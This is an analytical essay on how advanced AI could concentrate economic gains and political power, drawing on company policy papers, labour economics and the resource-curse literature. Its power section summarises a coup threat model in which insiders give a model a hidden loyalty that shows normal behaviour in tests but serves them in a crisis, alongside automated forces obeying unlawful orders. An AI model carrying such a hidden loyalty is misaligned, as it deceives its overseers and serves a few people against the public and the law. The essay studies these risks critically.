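# Sharing the Economic Gains of Advanced AI and Keeping Its Power Under Democratic Control

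## The question and the main proposals

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence able to do most cognitive work at or above the level of skilled people. Companies also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and powerful AI, and they call systems well beyond human ability superintelligence. A handful of firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. If their systems replace much human work, income that workers now earn could go to the systems' owners instead. Very few people could also be able to carry out decisions that now need the cooperation of many, from clerks to soldiers.

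Who would get the income from advanced AI, who would make the decisions, and what should AI firms do about it? Concentration of gains means that a large share of the income and wealth from AI goes to a few people, firms or countries. Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies can decide for everyone else without effective checks. The usual answer to concentrated power is democratic oversight, in which bodies that answer to the public, such as legislatures, courts and regulators, control AI developers and users. All of this depends on how much work AI will replace and how fast, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 web page that introduces the company's policy proposals, prepares for three outcomes, with US unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10%, or at an unprecedented level.

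AI developers raise this worry too. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), describes one possible future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and the power it brings, and another in which people hold that power in a decentralized way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with a company web page. Both men run firms that would be among that handful, and a warning like theirs can be sincere and still be good for business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reads Altman's post as partly a defence of OpenAI's commercial choices, and Altman does attribute the company's huge purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity.

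### Income, ownership, access and control

Arguments about "sharing AI" tend to conflate four things: income, ownership, access and control. Income is the money that AI brings in, whether it reaches people as wages, profits, public services or cash payments. Ownership is legal title to the assets that produce this money, chiefly company shares, which an owner can sell, leave to their children and usually vote with. Access is permission to use AI systems at a certain price and on certain terms. Control is the power to decide how developers build AI and how people may use it, including which model to train next, what it will refuse to do, and when to release it or switch it off.

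The blurring is easy to find in the companies' own writing. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) warned against a future in which a few institutions hold "most of the capability and most of the upside" (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist). Capability is a matter of access and control, and upside is a matter of income and ownership. One of the three goals the paper set for OpenAI is a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, which would give people access but would not by itself give them a share of the company's profits or a say in its decisions. Altman had been more careful in April, when he wrote that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes should also settle the key decisions about it.

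A country can share the income from AI generously while one company keeps control of the technology. Suppose a company runs most of the AI in a country of 50 million people and pays every citizen $12,000 a year out of its profits, $600 billion in all, on terms that let it stop at any time. The legislature takes up a bill to send inspectors into the company's data centres. The directors can put pressure on legislators without threatening anyone, by announcing that they are reviewing the dividend because of the bill's likely costs. A family of four stands to lose $48,000 a year, and every legislator hears from such families before the vote.

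The dividend has made the citizens richer, but it has also given the company new power over them, because the company can freely cut off the payments. Someone with $12,000 a year can turn down a bad job, so the money gives citizens some power against employers, but none against the company that pays them. Having a government pay the dividend instead would not help much if ministers could cut off the payments as freely.

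Each repair to the case would fix only one problem. A law making the dividend an entitlement would remove the threat but give citizens no say over what the company builds. Shares without votes would give them property that the directors could not take back, though the directors could still decide how much to pay out each year. Cheap access to the company's models would help people in their work and studies, but the company could change the terms. The legislature might win its inspectors and a power to block dangerous models even if the company paid the public nothing, which would give the public control without income.

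The four affect one another, since shares usually carry votes and profits pay for lobbying. But if a proposal achieves one of them, its supporters still have to show how it would achieve any other.

OpenAI is a real example of ownership and control being separated. The company began as a nonprofit and finished reorganising its for-profit business in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, remains in control of the business and holds shares then worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the same change as OpenAI giving up almost three-quarters of nonprofit control to private investors and employees. That fraction matches the shares they hold, but on Taylor's account the nonprofit kept control. Readers would misunderstand the company if they took either statement to describe both ownership and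 control.

Much of what developers have offered so far also resembles the invented dividend in that they can withdraw it. Altman's post includes adaptability among its five principles. Under that heading, Altman expects OpenAI's operating principles to change and promises to be open about when, how and why. Promising to give notice of changes is a weaker commitment than promising to keep the principles. Anthropic concedes that when employers adopt AI, their voluntary efforts to keep and retrain staff are no substitute for a government response that holds companies to the same standard.

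### The companies and their scale

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The final total was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). By the close of the first day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the shares dipped below $83 the following week and stood at $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. Those prices imply values of a little under $1.5 trillion and nearly $1.8 trillion.

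OpenAI is still privately held and plans to list its shares in 2027. In early November it was reportedly raising up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories are part of much larger companies, so they have no separate market price. For comparison, Apple is worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and the chipmaker Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News. Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI, so some of its gains would go to their shareholders.

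A valuation is a guess about future profits, not money that is ready to be shared. Most of the argument about sharing concerns profits that nobody has made yet. Deutscher cites press reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, and that the company had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. Its valuation is 25 times its yearly revenue, and its commitments are 13 times.

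Even if the valuations are taken at face value, the amount per person depends on who counts as "everyone". Anthropic's value at its first-day close and OpenAI's reported valuation total $3 trillion. Divided equally, that is a one-time sum of about $366 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about $8,800 for each of the roughly 340 million residents of the United States.

OpenAI has promised to spend those hundreds of billions on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and its cost is one reason so few firms can train a frontier model. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A thousand English words is about 1,300 tokens. Developers commonly charge business customers by the token, and a tax on AI use could be based on the same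 units.

Most people use the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic through a service, with the model running on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can raise the price, change the model or close a user's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model themselves. The developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights therefore gives access and much of the control over use to anyone who downloads them, including careless users, although running a large model still takes a lot of compute.

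Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The directors need not put that purpose first, and the shareholders still own the company and its profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stricter rule for OpenAI when they allowed its reorganisation. On safety and security decisions, its directors must consider only the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials secured.

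### The main documents

OpenAI made a promise about the gains from AI before those gains arrived. Its 2018 Charter declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages affairs on another's behalf. The Charter attached no sum to this duty. In a 2020 report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out how a firm could put such a promise in a contract. Their windfall clause is a binding promise to give away a rising share of profits if they become extremely large.

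Proposals that need a legislature came later. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine kinds of policy from economists and other researchers. They range from grants for training workers to taxes on tokens and public wealth funds, which hold assets on behalf of all citizens. The company deserves some credit for including taxes on tokens or compute, which it noted would reduce its own revenue, but it committed itself to less by saying that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

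Amodei's long essay "The Adolescence of Technology" appeared in January 2026. In April OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas that it called early and exploratory and that had drawn more than 400 responses by June. Anthropic published two policy frameworks in June, one on the safety of advanced models and one on the economy. By September the focus had shifted to the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could keep up. On 30 November both companies issued statements: OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

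| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI, *Charter* | General promises, with a primary duty to humanity |
| 2020 | O'Keefe and colleagues, *The Windfall Clause* | A contract to give away part of extreme profits |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* | Nine kinds of economic policy, sorted by severity of disruption |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI's dangers, among them lasting job loss and seizures of power |
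| April 2026 | OpenAI, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* | Early ideas on opportunity, prosperity and institutions |
| April 2026 | Altman, *Our principles* | Five principles, the first against power in few hands |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework* | Independent testing, and government power to block models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, *Economic Policy Framework* | US responses to three levels of unemployment |
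| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Safety, tax, science, state power and geopolitics |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit* | OpenAI's plan, including a personal AGI for everyone |
| September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | The case for slower progress in capabilities |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future* | Shared limits on AI's capability relative to people |
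| 30 November 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Five principles for legislation on frontier AI |

Two companies and their leaders wrote every document in the table except the windfall report. The June papers discussed income at length, but the November principles are about control. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists Amodei's five principles, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI improves AI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's two principles would let the limits on superintelligence loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company did not say where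 the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. None of the seven principles settles who would own the systems or receive the income from them.

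## How advanced AI could concentrate income and wealth

The argument that advanced AI will concentrate income and wealth rests on four premises. The first is that AI will replace human labour across most of the economy. The second is that income will then shift from workers to the owners of capital (the machines, software, buildings and other assets that firms use in production). The third is that a minority of people own most of that capital. The fourth is that a few AI firms will keep much of the new profit because rivals cannot match them.

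Wages could shrink as a share of income without making anyone poorer, if every citizen owned the same amount of capital. An AI firm could also earn monopoly profits without replacing many workers. Amodei sees a risk that the economy will get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", because AI may substitute for human thinking more generally than earlier technologies did, and may change the economy much faster.

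### Labour's share and the wage

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share. Economists often study the split with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity, written σ, measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker.

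Let K be capital, L labour and Y output, and suppose that capital starts with 40% of income:

Y = (0.4 K^r + 0.6 L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When K and L are both 1, output is also 1. If capital per worker then rises sixteenfold and the elasticity is 2, r is ½ and K^r is 4, so output rises to (1.6 + 0.6)², or 4.84. Labour's share is its own term divided by the whole bracket, so it falls from 60% to 0.6/2.2, or 27%. But workers' income more than doubles, from 0.6 to 1.32, because their smaller share is of a much larger output.

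With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.4/16 + 0.6), or 1.6. Labour's share rises to 96% because firms have far more machines than their workers can use well, which makes labour scarce.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Labour income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 96% | 2.6 times | 0.16 times |
| 1 | 3.0 times | 60% | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 27% | 2.2 times | 8.8 times |
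| Perfect substitutes | 7.0 times | 9% | unchanged | 16 times |

Labour income does not fall in any row. Even if machines and people are perfect substitutes, extra machines leave each worker as productive as before, so the wage does not change. A falling labour share means only that capital income is growing faster than wages. The share falls only if the elasticity is above 1, and most estimates from past data are below 1, though economists dispute them. Anyone who predicts a large shift to capital is therefore assuming that AI will replace people more easily than earlier machines did.

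US workers' pay is rising, but their share of output is falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in the nonfarm business sector at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly compensation rose by only 0.7% after inflation. The labour share has been drifting down since about 2000, so it would be rash to attribute most of the decline to AI.

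### When wages fall

For wages to collapse, AI has to take over tasks that only people could do before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by breaking work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one limits how much the rest can produce.

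Suppose machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks. As long as capital per worker is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), people work only on what machines cannot do, and they earn more than a machine would. With ten units of capital per worker, this lasts until machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%.

Automation can help workers for a long time before that point. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, the formula gives a wage that climbs from 1 with no automation to about 6.7 when machines can do 83% of tasks, then drops back to 1 by the time they can do 91%. During that drop, output per worker rises from about 8.6 to 11, so labour's share falls from 78% to 9%. By then, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people must do work that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs.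 The elasticity affects how steeply the wage falls, but the 91% threshold depends only on capital per worker.

More capital postpones the fall. With twenty units of capital per worker, the limit is 95%, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. If some harder tasks always remain for people, wages can keep rising as long as automation is slow enough. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wages fall and then stagnate.

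But if there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines will eventually do all of them, and no amount of saving can protect wages. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a milder simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, and wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

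Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, so if AI can do all of those tasks, it can do the new jobs too. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves defining a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. The common argument that new technology creates new jobs therefore reassures workers only if some tasks stay beyond AI's reach or society reserves them for people, as it might with judges and priests. In Korinek and Suh's model, AI could also speed up research enough to raise the returns to both labour and capital. A shortage of something that nobody can produce, such as land or certain minerals, would make things worse for workers.

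### How much work AI will take over

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected far smaller effects. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he forecast how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those, and that it would cut the cost of doing them by 14.4%. Multiplying these figures gives a ten-year gain of 0.66%, or roughly 0.06% a year. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn brings the total below 0.53%.

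The inputs to that calculation were weak from the start. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from two experiments published in 2023. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) redid the calculation using results from newer models and assuming that models would keep improving. It multiplied 19.9% of tasks by a 175% gain in productivity and by labour's 57% share of costs, which gives an overall productivity gain of about 20% over the decade.

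That is 30 times Acemoglu's figure, but better models explain only a small part of the difference. The new calculation leaves out the 23% profitability filter, and restoring it gives 4.6%. The calculation also treats a 175% gain in output per hour as a 175% cost saving, when producing 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. With both corrections, the total is about 1.7%. None of these figures is exact, because the formula is an approximation for small changes and the profitable share should rise as AI gets cheaper. Still, the dispute is as much about how widely firms will adopt AI as about what it can do.

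Acemoglu's estimate was still roughly 0.55% in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). National statistics cannot yet settle the matter. US labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out.

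Acemoglu forecasts a small effect over ten years, which does not refute Korinek and Suh, who ask what happens if AI can eventually do everything. He deliberately left out the possibility that AI would transform science because he thought it unlikely within the decade. The two papers partly agree on the direction of the effect, since Acemoglu also expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income.

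There are two good reasons why capable AI might still replace few people. First, some work may remain a bottleneck. If AI does half of a project for free and the other half costs as much as before, the project's cost only halves, and the people doing the remaining half become more valuable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites recent work by the economist Jones on how such "weak links" could prevent growth from accelerating. Second, demand may grow. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment to expand. Suppose AI doubles what each accountant can do and halves the price. Firms then need 50% more staff if customers buy three times as much, but 25% fewer if they buy one and a half times as much. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the optimistic case, but the arithmetic is sound.

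### Evidence from the US labour market

So far, the signs that AI is replacing workers are mostly among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, split them into five groups, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

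Employment of workers aged 22 to 25, however, fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Base pay has shown little sign of adjusting.

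It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the researchers Iscenko and Millet point to interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points in 2022 and 2023, and new workers usually suffer first when hiring slows. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which counts against this explanation. Other objections to the AI explanation are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. The three economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

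Studies of unemployment are less consistent. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are not leaving or losing jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. A labour-market study published by Anthropic in March 2026 ranked occupations partly by how people use Claude. It found no clear difference in unemployment trends between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no measured exposure, using a method that could detect a gap of about one percentage point. It also found that young people's rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by 14% compared with 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

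The latest graduates have not clearly fared worse either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in survey data for June to August 2026, even after including people who said they wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI, and consider AI an important factor but not the dominant one.

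AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations but not yet replaced labour broadly. This is only modestly reassuring. Wages in Korinek and Suh's example peak when machines can do 83% of tasks, so a healthy labour market early on is weak evidence of how workers will fare later. AI is also used far less than it could be. Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Claude's use covered 33%.

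### Who owns the capital

The effect of AI on inequality depends heavily on who owns capital. In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. It does not become poor when wages collapse, because it receives everything the machines produce. In reality, most people live mainly on their wages, and in the United States the richest tenth of households own the great majority of the shares that households hold.

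In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, if the top tenth own 80% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages, their share of all income rises from 50% to 66%. The other nine-tenths still become more than three times richer than before. If everyone instead owned the same amount of capital, the top tenth's share would fall from 22% to about 15%, so the same shift from wages to capital would reduce inequality.

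AI could also change inequality among workers, but it is hard to predict in which direction. The most exposed workers in Anthropic's study earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, so replacing them might narrow the gap between high and low wages. Lower-paid workers would gain little from this if the savings went to shareholders. Acemoglu found no evidence that AI would reduce inequality in labour income. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising for a shrinking group of superstars while most workers' skills lose their value.

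Buying shares now is a limited remedy, although many workers already own some through pensions and anyone with savings can buy more. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so much of the gain from a successful AI company has gone to its founders, employees and early investors by the time the public can buy in. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 earns an unusually high return only if the company does better than that price implied. The largest owners also live in a few countries, and governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue as income moved to capital.

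### AI firms' profits and their competitors

Economic rent is profit above what is needed to keep a business going, and it usually comes from scarcity or weak competition. Korinek and Suh's model assumes competitive markets and so has no rents, but the labour share of income can still fall to almost nothing. Rents would concentrate income further by directing more of the capital income to the owners of a few firms.

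Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year for a job that an AI system could do for $5,000 in running costs. A developer without rivals could charge almost $100,000 and keep about $95,000 after those costs. If several developers offer equally good systems, the price falls towards $5,000 and the employer saves the difference. If the employer also has competitors, most of the saving eventually reaches its customers through lower prices, and the worker whom the system replaced benefits only as one of those customers.

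An open-weight model can hold prices down even if it is not quite as good. If it does $90,000 worth of the work and also costs $5,000 to run, the employer will pay at most $15,000 for the better system, and the developer's margin shrinks from $95,000 to $10,000. But an open model that cannot do the job at all puts no limit on the price, so the developer's earnings depend on how long open models take to catch up. If they take six months, the developer can collect about $47,500 from this job before the price drops. If they take two years, it can collect $190,000.

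The developer also has to pay for training out of these margins. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres are more than 13 times its yearly revenue, so if open models follow closely, it might never earn a rent. This is a serious objection to the idea that a few AI developers will capture most of the gains. The objection weakens if AI begins to do most AI research, because a six-month lead could then mean a much larger gap in ability. A developer could also keep its best model private and use it to compete with its own customers.

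Even if AI gets cheaper, the money may go to other large companies. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites earlier research that found faster growth at firms that invested in AI, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. An employer with little competition can keep what it saves on wages, whichever AI model it uses.

Open-weight models also need chips, so the owners of scarce chips can charge for them even if the model is free. Investors value Nvidia at about twice what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. Korinek and Suh think compute may earn very high returns at first but later, perhaps after a long time, only the same return as other capital. That would end the rents of chipmakers and data-centre owners, but capital owners as a whole would still receive most of the income, and the wages of people whose work the chips had replaced would not recover.

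## How advanced AI could concentrate political power

Workers who lose their jobs to AI would lose bargaining power as well as wages, because they could no longer threaten to strike. Governments also depend on people who could stop working, from soldiers to tax clerks, and several writers fear that AI will end this dependence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers need many people's cooperation, as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and those people can withhold it.
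2. Advanced AI could do so much of this work that rulers would need very few of them.
3. A small number of people would control the AI.
4. Laws that limit power work only if the people who carry out orders can refuse unlawful ones.
5. Therefore, a small number of people could come to decide for everyone else without effective checks.

### Why rulers need cooperation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens largely because they need them. A state funded by taxes gains when its people are educated and productive, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. History only partly supports this argument, because people have to act together to use the leverage that being needed gives them. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers for seventy years and still did not let them choose their government.

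Suppose a president loses an election and orders 10,000 soldiers, police officers and officials to help keep the presidency by force. The plan needs at least 7,000 of them, but only 1,000 would obey, so it fails. If AI systems did most of the work, the same plan might need only 800 people, and the refusal of the other 9,000 would no longer stop it. AI could have this effect without replacing everyone, as long as it reduced the number of people a ruler needs below the number who are loyal.

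In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that advanced AI could leave too few "fingers on the button". Autocrats today have to rely on other people, who often have limits to how cruel they are willing to be, but one person or a handful could run an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's help.

Legal limits on power depend on people to enforce them. Courts rely on police officers and other officials to carry out their rulings. The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the US military's role in domestic policing, works only if military officers follow it. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to.

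A developer could also train a military AI system to refuse unlawful orders. Because every copy would run the same model, all of them would refuse together, whereas a human army might split. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once. Automation therefore moves the decision whether to obey from thousands of soldiers to the few people who train and command the system.

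### A sudden seizure of power

People who plan a coup usually need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. AI could make a small group sufficient, which would make the plan easier to keep secret. If each member has a 2% chance of giving it away, a group of 100 has about a 13% chance of keeping the secret, and a group of five has about a 90% chance.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could fill it with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law. Insiders at a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests and daily work but acted on their behalf in a crisis. Or a few people with exclusive access to a model far more capable than anyone else's could use it to plan a takeover.

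A legislature can forbid AI systems that openly serve one leader, but systems with hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. A government that buys a model has to trust the seller that it has no such loyalty, unless independent inspectors can examine how the company trained it. Exclusive access to a model is most dangerous when the public, and perhaps even the company's own board, does not know that the model exists.

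Unlike a president, company insiders have no army, so they would probably need the state to have already automated its forces using their model. Amodei admits that it is awkward to call AI companies a threat while heading one, but he ranks them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He says that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would have to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

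That order suits Anthropic, since Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling advanced chips to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends taking Amodei's views seriously while remembering how much money he has at stake. The order is still defensible, because China's government already combines strong AI with mass surveillance and cannot be voted out.

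### A company that acts like a state

A company could also gain power slowly and in public. Amodei gives two precedents. The East India Company, a British trading firm, took on the functions of a state in India, conquering much of the country with its own army and collecting taxes there. In the Gilded Age, the period of rapid industrial growth in the late nineteenth-century United States, large companies worked through the existing government and had great influence over legislatures.

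Both precedents also show governments regaining control, though slowly. The British Parliament began regulating the East India Company in 1773 but did not take over its rule of India until 1858. In the United States, the Supreme Court broke up John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911. Amodei calculates that Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of annual US output, a share that would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk had about $700 billion in January 2026. But Rockefeller's fortune did not prevent the breakup, so wealth on this scale does not guarantee control of the state.

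An AI company might be harder to rein in than Standard Oil was if the government could not function without it. Standard Oil sold an essential product, but it did not do the work of the officials who investigated it. Suppose a government uses one company's models to assess taxes, run hospitals and coordinate air defence, and has dismissed most of the staff who used to do this work. Changing suppliers would take two years. If the competition authority proposed breaking up the company, ministers would have to consider what would happen if the service got worse during the dispute, even if the company never threatened them.

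Governments can become dependent on AI companies in other ways. Amodei notes that data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which gives the government a reason to go easy on the industry. He also notes that technology companies have been reluctant to criticise the government. AI companies could also use their products to influence the opinions of tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei thinks AI, chip and application companies could plausibly take in a combined $3 trillion or so a year and be worth about $30 trillion.

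### Losing influence without a plot

The public can lose political power even if nobody sets out to take it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is by voting, buying, protesting and striking, and the other is by doing the institutions' work. A caseworker who finds a rule cruel can bend it or tell a newspaper. When an agency replaces that caseworker with AI to save money, the public loses a small check on the agency that was never written into law. Each replacement may be sensible, and an agency, company or country that holds back may fall behind those that do not.

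Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out, and few citizens could follow the reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people grow richer while losing their say, and absolute disempowerment if they cannot even secure the basics, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. These changes could reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

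Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. States build schools, roads and honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI, states would lose this financial reason to invest. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as some people expect, that demand does not give a government a reason to fund schools. They would take it as a warning sign if AI companies' share of government revenue approached the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country.

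Drago and Laine probably underestimate how much voting protects people who do not work. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. But the state still needs other people's work, so this example does not show that elections would protect a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

Poverty would be a political choice for a long time, because governments could afford to prevent it. If AI multiplied output by ten, a country could keep everyone at today's average standard of living with about a tenth of its output, far less than rich countries now collect in tax. The cost would be higher if AI drove up the price of land and energy. Drago and Laine object that a state which taxed AI to support its people could fall behind its rivals, but a rival that didn't spend that tenth on support would have to gain a lot from it to get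 a decisive advantage.

They accept that incentives do not determine everything, but argue that incentives tend to prevail in the long run. In one of their examples, the scarcity of bronze in the ancient world allowed a small elite of chariot-riding warriors to dominate the battlefield. Iron later allowed societies to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. Such examples may explain changes over centuries, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular democracy will survive the next twenty years.

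### The comparison with oil

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse governments and poorer people than they otherwise would. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such resources instead of taxing its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test three ways oil might keep autocrats in power. Rulers can keep taxes low and hand out money and jobs, so that people demand less of them. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, oil-based growth may not bring the social changes, such as a better-educated population, that often lead to democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

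Rulers with oil money can still choose to treat their people well. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Omanis received far more of the income but had no more power to remove their ruler.

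Norway is an oil-rich democracy whose public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that discoveries usually harm democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already very democratic. That finding is encouraging for democracies that lead in AI. However, Norway still relies on its people's work and the taxes on their wages, and oil cannot replace its soldiers and officials, as advanced AI might.

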